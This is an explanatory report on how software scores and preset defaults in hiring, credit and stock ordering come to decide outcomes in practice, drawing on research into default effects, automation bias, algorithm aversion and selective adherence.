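# How algorithmic recommendations in hiring, credit and operations become de facto decisions

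## When a recommendation is really the decision

Software often scores, ranks or proposes something that an employee with formal authority then accepts or rejects. Recruiters handle job applications this way, loan officers handle credit files and store managers handle stock orders. The employee may do anything from fully reassessing the case to clicking a button, and the paperwork may look the same either way.

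### From data to outcome

A job applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the employer's system searches the material for certain words, skills or qualifications and turns it into a score or a rank. High scorers may go forward to a hiring manager, while applicants below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at their applications, according to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Involving a manager does not make it much clearer who decides. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment, describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice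 starts with the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

In lending, the score comes from a scorecard. The FDIC (2024), a US banking supervisor, explains the method in a chapter of its credit card examination manual dated 2007. Modellers normally sample at least 1,000 good past accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. They pick out the characteristics that best predict repayment, such as past credit performance, current debts and time with the current employer. Each answer on a new application earns points, which add up to a score. Management sets a cutoff by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. If a high score means low risk, the bank lends at or above the cutoff and refuses below it. Some banks also define a band of scores for which a loan officer makes the final decision after further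 review.

Stock ordering works the same way. Suppose a supermarket's software forecasts demand for yoghurt from past sales, subtracts what is already on the shelf and recommends ordering 60 cases. Orders above a set value need the manager's approval, but this one is below it, so it goes to the warehouse at four o'clock unless the manager changes the number. A manager who knows that the school across the road closes next week can reduce the order to 40.

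### The terms

A recommendation is a score, rank, label or proposed action that software gives to the reviewer, the person who formally decides. The applicant's colour, the borrower's score and the figure of 60 cases are all recommendations. A cutoff is the score above or below which a case automatically advances, fails or goes to a reviewer. A default is the outcome that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing further, such as the delivery of 60 cases. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, such as the manager typing in 40.

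A de facto decision is a recommendation that determines the outcome in practice, even though a person formally decides. For example, a manager clicked "reject" for each of the red candidates above, but the label had already determined the result.

### Acting alone, nearly always accepted, or one input among several

Some software acts without a person reviewing its output. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter, and hiring software can reject applicants who score below a threshold in the same way. It is unclear how common this is in hiring. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Kyra Wilson, a researcher quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), cites another survey in which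 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject anyone without human review. Both figures are self-reported, and employers may misjudge their own practices.

The ICO's own findings support that doubt. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the regulator often saw signs that managers were unlikely to open the files of low scorers. This is the arrangement in which a person formally decides but accepts nearly every proposal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who are present but lack the practical capacity to judge independently. The ICO's evidence comes from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, and its *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as neither an audit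 nor an investigation. The evidence shows that the problem exists among large recruiters, but not how widespread it is.

In the remaining arrangement, the reviewer considers the software's output but makes an independent judgment. The ICO's example is a recruiter who reads every candidate's score, answers and CV and weighs the tool's ranking against them before deciding.

A single hiring round can include both real human review and decisions that are automated in practice. A manager may read a green-rated candidate's application carefully but simply click to confirm the system's recommendation for a red-rated one. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal article on European data protection law, raises the possibility that a process with otherwise adequate human review could still be automated for some people. Whether the recommendation is really the decision therefore has to be assessed for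 each case, or at least for each score band.

Asking whether the process can run without a person doesn't help much either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human "gate", without whom no decision comes out, from a human "switch", who can step in but isn't needed for the process to run. The yoghurt manager is a switch, while a loan officer whose signature the bank requires is a gate. But an officer who signs whatever appears on the screen has no more effect on the outcome than a store manager who never opens the order form.

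### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

A high agreement rate does not show whether reviewers are making the decisions themselves. The agreement rate is the number of decisions that match the recommendation divided by the total number of decisions; *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the "agreement fraction". The rate could be 95% because the model is good and careful reviewers keep reaching the same answer, or because nobody checks.

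People can agree with a recommendation without deferring to it, as a court experiment shows. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. A risk tool produced a recommendation for every case, and chance determined whether the judge saw it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. An employer or a bank could run the same check by recording its software's recommendations without showing them to the people making the decisions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment.

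Laboratory researchers get around the problem in another way, by asking people for an answer before the advice appears and then counting how often those who disagreed switch to the software's answer. For quantities, they use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the recommendation, as a share of the gap between it and their first answer. A store manager who planned to order 40 cases, sees a recommendation of 60 and orders 55 has moved 15 of the 20 cases, a weight of 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces such measures to older research on how people take advice from each other. The measures are useful, but they need a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice, and there is no such record when the reviewer opens a file with the score already on it.

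### Influence

A better test changes the recommendation and leaves the case alone. Influence is the resulting change in the chance of a given decision. For a refusal:

influence = P(refuse | recommendation is "refuse") − P(refuse | recommendation is "accept")

Both probabilities must refer to the same files. In the Wisconsin data, when judges saw the tool's output, they imposed cash bail after 51.6% of recommendations for cash bail and 11.4% of recommendations for release. That difference of about 0.40 overstates the tool's influence, because the same subtraction gives about 0.28 for hearings where the judge didn't see the output. The tool recommends cash bail for people whose records would worry a judge anyway, so comparing different files counts the judge's own concern as the tool's influence.

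McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider what one person would decide on one case under each possible recommendation. A manager complies if they would hire when the software recommends hiring and would not hire when it recommends against. A manager who would make the same decision either way ignores the recommendation, and one who would do the opposite each time defies it. Averaged over many files, influence equals the share of files on which reviewers comply minus the share on which they defy. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that no one defies the recommendation, since doing so makes little sense with a reasonable tool. Influence is then the share of files on which the recommendation settles the outcome.

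Two hypothetical banks each decide 1,000 applications a month. At each bank, the officers' decisions match the recommendation 950 times, an agreement rate of 95%. Each bank then makes two copies of each of 100 borderline files, identical except that one carries the recommendation "refuse" and the other "accept", and gives the two copies to different officers.

| | Refusals when the recommendation is "refuse" | Refusals when it is "accept" | Influence |
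|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 52 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 0.05 |
| Second bank | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 |

At the first bank, the officers decide. Its high agreement rate comes from easy files. If 900 of the 1,000 files are clear-cut and the officers agree with the model on 890 of those, they need to agree on only 60 of the 100 hard ones to reach 95%. At the second bank, the software's recommendation determines the outcome for 80 of the 100 borderline files. The officers would have refused ten of the others and accepted ten whatever the screen showed. With 100 copies on each side, a gap of five refusals has a standard error of about seven, so the first bank cannot distinguish its result from zero. The second bank's result is far too large to be due to chance.

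Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment of this type in hiring. They had 528 people choose among candidates using simulated AI recommendations with varying racial bias. According to the University of Washington, participants who saw no recommendations showed little bias, while those who saw them mirrored the software's bias. HR Dive reported that participants followed even severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. That figure measures only agreement, so it is evidence of influence only when combined with the comparison to people who chose unaided.

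The test has practical limits. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people respond to a tool as a whole as well as to each output. A bank that reverses too many recommendations will therefore teach its officers to distrust the software and end up measuring that distrust. Influence can also change as reviewers get used to a tool, and Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. Finally, a sample of files from reviewers' desks leaves out everyone the cutoff has already removed. For those applicants influence is 1, because the score decides the outcome without a reviewer.

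### Who decides, and whether the outcomes are good

High influence is not in itself a fault, because a better-informed source should affect a decision. A loan officer who learns from the software that an applicant has three undisclosed debts, for example, should change their decision. Knowing who decides in practice therefore does not establish whether the resulting decisions are good.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did better by deferring more to an AI. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, and participants saw it in four formats of increasing detail. They followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 61.8% of trials with the least detailed format and 66.9% with the most detailed. The improvement came from following the advice more often, not from getting better at spotting bad advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation without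 reading it would have reached 75%.

The Wisconsin trial found the opposite. Showing the judge the recommendation did not change the error rate, and the tool on its own tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. The judge would probably have made more mistakes by following the tool more often.

A reviewer can also give weight to a score and still notice when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a child-welfare hotline's software displayed some miscalculated risk scores. Among calls with the same displayed score, staff were more likely to pursue those whose risk the software had understated. They were worse at catching overstated risk, except among the highest scores. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff working with an algorithm made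 more equitable choices about whom to investigate than staff alone did or the algorithm alone would have.

McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms on the same task. The assisted people performed best in only 16 of them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's own simulated hiring task, the most successful design was based on the assumption that people would follow recommendations mainly when they were unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both unaided participants and the best algorithm alone.

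## Default effects: why the preset outcome tends to stand

A recommendation can become the decision because the software has already entered it as the answer, as when a yoghurt order goes out unless the manager changes it. People end up with an outcome more often when it is preset than when they have to choose it, which is called the default effect. Most of the evidence concerns people making decisions about their own savings or bodies, so it applies only indirectly to recruiters and loan officers.

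### Pensions and organ donation

The best-known field evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company where employees used to have to sign up for the 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. From April 1998 the company enrolled new recruits automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The earlier group had been eligible for only three months by then, but a year later its participation was still only 49%.

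Most automatically enrolled employees also kept the preset details. Of this group, 61% had exactly the company's combination of participation, rate and fund, which only 1% of longer-serving employees had chosen. Some of them would have saved more without the preset. Before the change, the most common contribution was 6% of pay. Afterwards, more people contributed the preset 3% than the rise in participation could explain, and Madrian and Shea calculate that this excess was about 12% of the new recruits. A preset value can therefore replace a decision that people would have made for themselves, as well as fill in for one they would have put off.

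Among participants automatically enrolled in a pension, the share still on the full default fell from 92% to 57% over 15 months. Defaults may not weaken this way in hiring, because savers can change their pension choices at any time, while a recruiter who confirms a rejection may never open the file again.

The other founding study is about organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate. When the default was to be a donor, 82% did. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed. The effect of a default therefore depends on what people would have done without it. Presetting "donor" added almost nothing to the 79% rate, while presetting "non-donor" roughly halved it.

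Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In the four where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had consented. Where the law presumed consent, at least 86% counted as consenting, including people who had never thought about the matter. Actual donations differed far less, with an estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it, because families can object and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, treats presumed consent as one factor among many. A default settles the outcome only if no later step reopens the question, so a preselected "reject" that closes an application is more likely to stand than a preselected "advance" that sends it to an interview.

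Chandrashekar and Hanne (2020), in *Default Effects and Framing Effects*, repeated the donation experiment as part of a project with 1,920 participants and found the default effect again. The full paper, *Defaults versus framing*, also reports a failed replication of another well-known default study, about consent to receive health information. In that replication, the wording of the question affected responses but the default did not.

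### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations compared with making people opt in. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. Results varied very widely, with 46 showing a positive effect, ten no significant effect and two a negative effect. About 98% of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance.

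Jachimowicz and colleagues compared only opting out with opting in, and left out comparisons with a forced choice. In the donation experiment, nearly all of the gap was between opting in and choosing with no default. An employer that replaces a blank form with a preselected answer should therefore not expect a change of 27 points.

Researchers also dispute whether such averages are inflated, since journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Most of the debate has been about nudges in general, which change how options are presented but not the options themselves. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for missing null results and got 0.04. Its estimate for "structure" nudges, the group that includes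 defaults, was 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive. That figure rose to 0.23 when the analysis kept only the most precise estimate from each study, and the data then favoured a real effect by about three to one.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different studies. Maier's team called the issue important in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, and their original letter had already said that some nudges might work even if the average was zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) added that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since about 91% of the published estimates are positive, an average near zero would then imply that a large group of nudges backfired and went unpublished. The same data would also fit most nudges having small effects and a few having large ones. The dispute continues.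 Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied a correction to climate studies and stated their conclusion in the title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

For defaults specifically, Jachimowicz and colleagues' own checks suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, though they warn that one of these checks is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. The pension result is also hard to attribute to selective publication, because it comes from a company's records and the gap is very large. Defaults can clearly have powerful effects, but no average from this literature can predict how a preselected button will affect a loan officer's decisions.

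### Three explanations, and what they predict for software

The first explanation is effort. Keeping the preset answer takes one click or none, while changing it means forming a view and then acting on it. If effort is the cause, the source of the preset should not matter, and a hurried recruiter would keep even a randomly chosen answer. The effect should also grow with the number of steps an override takes and shrink when people have more time. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found roughly this effect of time in four experiments. Defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. This suggests that reviewers who spend a few seconds on each file may be especially likely to keep the preset.

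Effort can't fully explain default effects, because Johnson and Goldstein's participants could change the preset answer with one click. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how hard each study's design made switching, and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. But few of the studies varied effort as much as institutions do. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement.

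People may also read the preset option as advice. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated three earlier studies of this implied endorsement with 602 Americans and confirmed their findings. In Madrian and Shea's workplace study, employees hired before April 1998 were never automatically enrolled and had to pick their own fund. Yet those who joined the plan after automatic enrolment began for new hires were much more likely to pick the money market fund, the new hires' default, than those who had joined before. Madrian and Shea's most plausible explanation is that these employees took the default as advice from the company.

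If reviewers keep a preset because they read it as a recommendation, the effect depends on who they think chose it. A loan officer may take a preselected "refuse" as the bank's policy, even if a developer chose it only because the form needed a starting value. The effect should weaken if the officer learns this or distrusts whoever set the default.

The remaining explanation is that the preset option becomes a reference point. People judge the alternatives as gains or losses compared with it, and losses weigh more. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this for algorithmic advice. In their model, a reviewer suffers an extra personal cost when an override turns out to be a mistake. Suppose a bank loses 1 unit by refusing a good borrower and 4 by lending to someone who doesn't repay. Lending is worthwhile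 if

risk of non-repayment ≤ 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now the software recommends refusal, and the officer expects to suffer a further 5 units of trouble if an override goes bad. The officer will lend only if

risk of non-repayment ≤ 1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

An officer who puts an applicant's risk at 15% after considering the recommendation believes that the bank should lend but refuses anyway. The model also allows for a penalty for wrongly refusing someone the software would accept. But banks seldom learn that a refused applicant would have repaid, so the pressure on officers is probably mostly to refuse. Making the override button easier to click or lowering the officer's opinion of the software would not help if the officer still expected the same trouble from overriding it.

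In Jachimowicz and colleagues' data, higher coder ratings for endorsement and for the reference point were each associated with larger default effects, although the reference-point result weakened under a stricter calculation. The ratings are rough guesses about what participants were thinking. The explanations can also apply together, as with a loan officer who is short of time, assumes the preset is policy and fears blame for a bad loan.

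### How workplace software creates a default

The simplest way to set a default is to preselect a button. A recruiter opens a file and finds "reject" already marked. The recruiter still has to press "next", but doing so without reading produces the software's answer.

Bulk acceptance makes the preset outcome even more likely to stand. A recruiter might have 200 applicants, 150 of them marked red, and a button that rejects all the red ones at once. Overriding one rejection means opening the file, changing the status and saving it, which might take two minutes. At that pace, reviewing all 150 individually would take five hours, while rejecting them all takes one click.

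When a recommendation takes effect automatically after a timeout, nobody has to click to approve it, so the yoghurt order goes through even if the manager is off sick. Some rent-setting software has a comparable automatic acceptance feature, which the section on operations covers.

A system can also preselect neither option but require a written reason only for an override. This isn't strictly a default, since nothing happens until the reviewer chooses, but it makes accepting the recommendation less work than rejecting it. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, note that some American courts combine the two methods, treating a risk tool's prediction as the presumptive answer and requiring judges to justify any departure from it.

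Sometimes an override takes a second person. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes a lending process with a traffic-light signal. Front-desk staff can see the credit scores but have no authority to change a clear signal, so for them it is more than a default. Unclear cases go to risk analysts. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he would never have thought could get a mortgage. He learned of the exception only because he asked, and a caseworker told him to process the case manually.

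### When nothing is preselected

Suppose a screen displays "recommended: refuse" above two blank buttons. There is no default by the definition used here, because the application stays undecided until the officer clicks. The recommendation may still act as advice or as a reference point, as it did for the employees who picked the money market fund unprompted. If officers nearly always click "refuse", the cause could be good advice, fear of blame or automation bias (which depends on trust in the source), but not fewer clicks, since both options take the same number.

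A forced choice with no recommendation also removes the software's advice. Even then, files that nobody decides on may have a default outcome, which is worth checking. If a recruiter must mark each applicant "advance" or "reject" but the vacancy closes on Friday, everyone still in the queue then is rejected in practice. Johnson and Goldstein argue that every policy has some outcome for people who take no action. In hiring software, that outcome may depend on the sorting order, since applicants at the bottom of the list are the most likely to be left undecided.

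An experiment could separate the effect of the preset from the effect of trust in the recommendation by varying the two independently. The table shows how a bank's decisions in borderline cases would differ from those made on a blank form if only one of the two influenced them.

| What the officer sees | If only the preset matters | If only trust in the software matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" preselected, labelled as the model's advice | More refusals | More refusals |
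| "Refuse" preselected, labelled as a random starting value | More refusals | No change |
| Model advises "refuse", nothing preselected | No change | More refusals |

Implied endorsement makes the contrast less clear, because an officer who treats the preset as advice would ignore one labelled random. The second row therefore mainly tests the effects of effort and the reference point.

Green and Chen recruited members of the public online, 732 for a task about loans and 1,156 for one about releasing defendants before trial. Each participant read 40 profiles and estimated the chance of a bad outcome in steps of 10%. Some saw an algorithm's estimate beside an empty form, and others saw the same estimate with the matching answer already filled in. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly in either task.

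This suggests that preselection adds little once people can see the algorithm's number, but it is weak evidence about offices. Accuracy is an indirect measure of how often people keep a preset answer. The participants earned bonuses for accuracy, could change the answer with one click and had no manager to worry about, so the experiment left out much of what would lead people to keep a default at work. The source was also always an algorithm, so the experiment did not test the middle row of the table.

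In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop*, 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some could adjust the recommendation, while others had to hand over the prediction completely. Being able to adjust it made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the results less accurate. The experiment did not vary whether an answer was preselected. A limited search found no experiment in hiring or credit that varies both preselection and the source of the recommendation, so it is unknown how much of reviewers' agreement with recommendations in those fields comes from preselection.

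## Automation bias: why people follow software

A reviewer may follow a recommendation even when nothing is preselected and accepting and rejecting it each take one click. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other available evidence, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on incorrect output from the software. For example, a loan officer refuses an applicant because the software reports a missed payment, although a bank statement in the file shows the applicant paid. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when the officer approves an application containing a forged payslip because no fraud warning appeared.

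### The flight simulator experiment

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka gives the fullest figures in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment.

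Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which needed constant attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. These events occurred 100 times over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always right.

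The aid worked properly for 88 events. For six it gave no prompt, and for another six it gave a prompt that conflicted with the instruments. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

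Over all 100 events, the students who had the aid did better than those who didn't. They did worse on the events where the aid failed, and Skitka and colleagues' summary, that performance was better without the aid, is true only of those events. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
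| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events with a wrong prompt or none | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore led to about 13 more correct responses for every 100 events it handled properly, and about 52 fewer for every 100 it got wrong. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation assumes that people would use a worse aid in the same way. It also counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in a cockpit or a bank.

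Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that professional pilots made similar mistakes. During simulated flights, a false message warned of an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. They then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough evidence to do so. When employers ask recruiters whether they check the software's output, the answers may likewise be sincere but inaccurate.

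In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found that 48 pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair helped to monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Teaching participants about both kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

### Attention, effort and responsibility

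The joystick task may help to explain these results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means failing to monitor a system because it seems to be working. The review found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It describes automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. Someone who has stopped looking at the gauges will miss a problem the system doesn't report and have no reason to doubt a false report.

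People can also make commission errors after looking at the evidence. One recruiter may never open the CV of a candidate marked red, while another may read it but give it too little weight because the label has already influenced their judgment. More time per file might help the first recruiter but would probably help the second less.

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. The magazine also describes two social explanations. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, and may treat the computer as another team member. They may also see it as an authority that knows more than they do.

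The students' questionnaires fit the idea of shared responsibility. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more commission errors (correlation 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But only 39 students answered, and they did so after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not seem to be the main reason the students followed most of its wrong prompts. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

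### Inattention, anchoring and justified trust

General inattention cannot explain the simulator results. The students without the aid had the same joystick task and gauges, yet missed only 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other group.

Anchoring is harder to rule out. People's estimates shift towards a number they have seen, even one that carries no information, such as a number from a spinning wheel. A loan officer who sees a risk score of 70 might give a higher estimate than one who sees 30, whether or not the officer trusts the software. Researchers can separate anchoring from trust in the software by keeping the number the same and changing its source.

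In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then saw the figure of 163 pounds and could revise their answer. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight of advice, the share of the gap between their first estimate and the figure that people closed, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Anchoring cannot explain the difference of 0.15, because everyone saw the same number. It may explain some of the remaining 0.30, along with a sensible willingness to learn from others.

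Trust in software can also be justified, as it was on the 88 ordinary events. Reliance becomes a bias when people have better evidence available and don't use it. This was easy to identify in the simulator because the gauges were always right. Recruiters have nothing as reliable to check against, because applicants exaggerate on their CVs and interviews can give a false impression. A researcher who sees a recruiter follow a doubtful recommendation therefore often cannot tell whether it was a mistake.

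### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found people relying on software too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants chose between a person's forecasts and those of a statistical model. In one task, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they and the model had been. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

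The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's results and a person's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Yet participants who had seen both sets of results were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

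Participants reacted more strongly to the model's errors than to human errors. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right.

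Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference, which they call algorithm appreciation. Besides the weight experiment, they asked people to predict the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Participants again gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

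The two sets of findings are compatible, because people often seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past performance, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own estimate and 88% chose it over another participant's. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also either preferred it or were indifferent.

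Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another possible explanation, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and human judgment when deciding for themselves. This does not fit the airline task well, because the task was the same in both papers and involved no decision on anyone's behalf. Nor does everyone favour algorithms at first. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 article, reports that people split about equally between choosing a human and an algorithm as decision-maker, and that many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, while many others did not.

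Algorithm appreciation is also much weaker than obedience. Participants preferred the algorithm to a human adviser, but those who guessed the man's weight moved less than halfway to its figure, which was only a pound off. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved only 34% of the way towards it, when adopting it completely would have been the better strategy.

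### Selective adherence

People may also follow software in some cases and disregard it in others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe one form of this, "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a group stereotype about the person concerned. In the second of three experiments in the Netherlands, they found this pattern among 904 participants, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

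The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. This experiment took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

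If selective adherence occurs in lending, a recommendation's influence will vary between groups. Suppose a "refuse" recommendation raises the chance of refusal by 60 percentage points for applicants from one group and by 30 points for otherwise similar applicants from another. Even if the software recommends refusal equally often for both, its recommendations will cause more refusals in the first group. Checking the software's outputs alone would not reveal this difference.

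Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three experiments, but they tested for it differently from Skitka and colleagues. They asked whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert, while the simulator study by Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. A caseworker who accepted every suggestion from both software and human experts would show no automation bias on Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's test, even though the software's recommendation would still determine the outcome.

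### Why the results differ

The experiments put people in very different positions, as the table shows.

| Experiments | Own answer before the advice? | Software's past errors shown? | Competing task? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | No | Only through the gauges | Yes | People followed 65% of wrong prompts |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | In practice rounds, for some | Yes, for some | No | People who saw the model's results chose it less |
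| Logg and colleagues | Yes, in most experiments | No | No | People gave the same advice more weight if it came from an algorithm |

People who have already given an answer can compare the advice with it and may want to defend it. The students in the simulator had no earlier answer, and often learned only from the prompt that a response was needed. A recruiter who opens a file with the score already displayed is closer to the students' position. But the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much it matters whether people answer before seeing the advice.

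A heavy workload probably makes people more likely to follow the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased overreliance, and other work in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias.

The effect of expertise is less consistent. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source, and were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy result is based on only three forecasts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. Expertise did not protect the pilots from the false fire warning, and radiologists at all levels of experience have read mammograms less accurately after wrong suggestions from software. Perhaps experts resist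 advice when they already have a firm opinion, but remain vulnerable to software's errors when they use it to find out what is happening.

### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, which might make errors easier to spot or more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

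The older pattern of commission errors therefore appeared again, among trained professionals who could have relied on their own knowledge. The trial was small, and it compared good advice with bad, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better without a model. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial, which should reduce the number of bad recommendations but could also give reviewers less reason to look for them. Omission errors deserve separate tests, because a model that summarises a 20-page loan file can leave out a fact that should have changed the decision.

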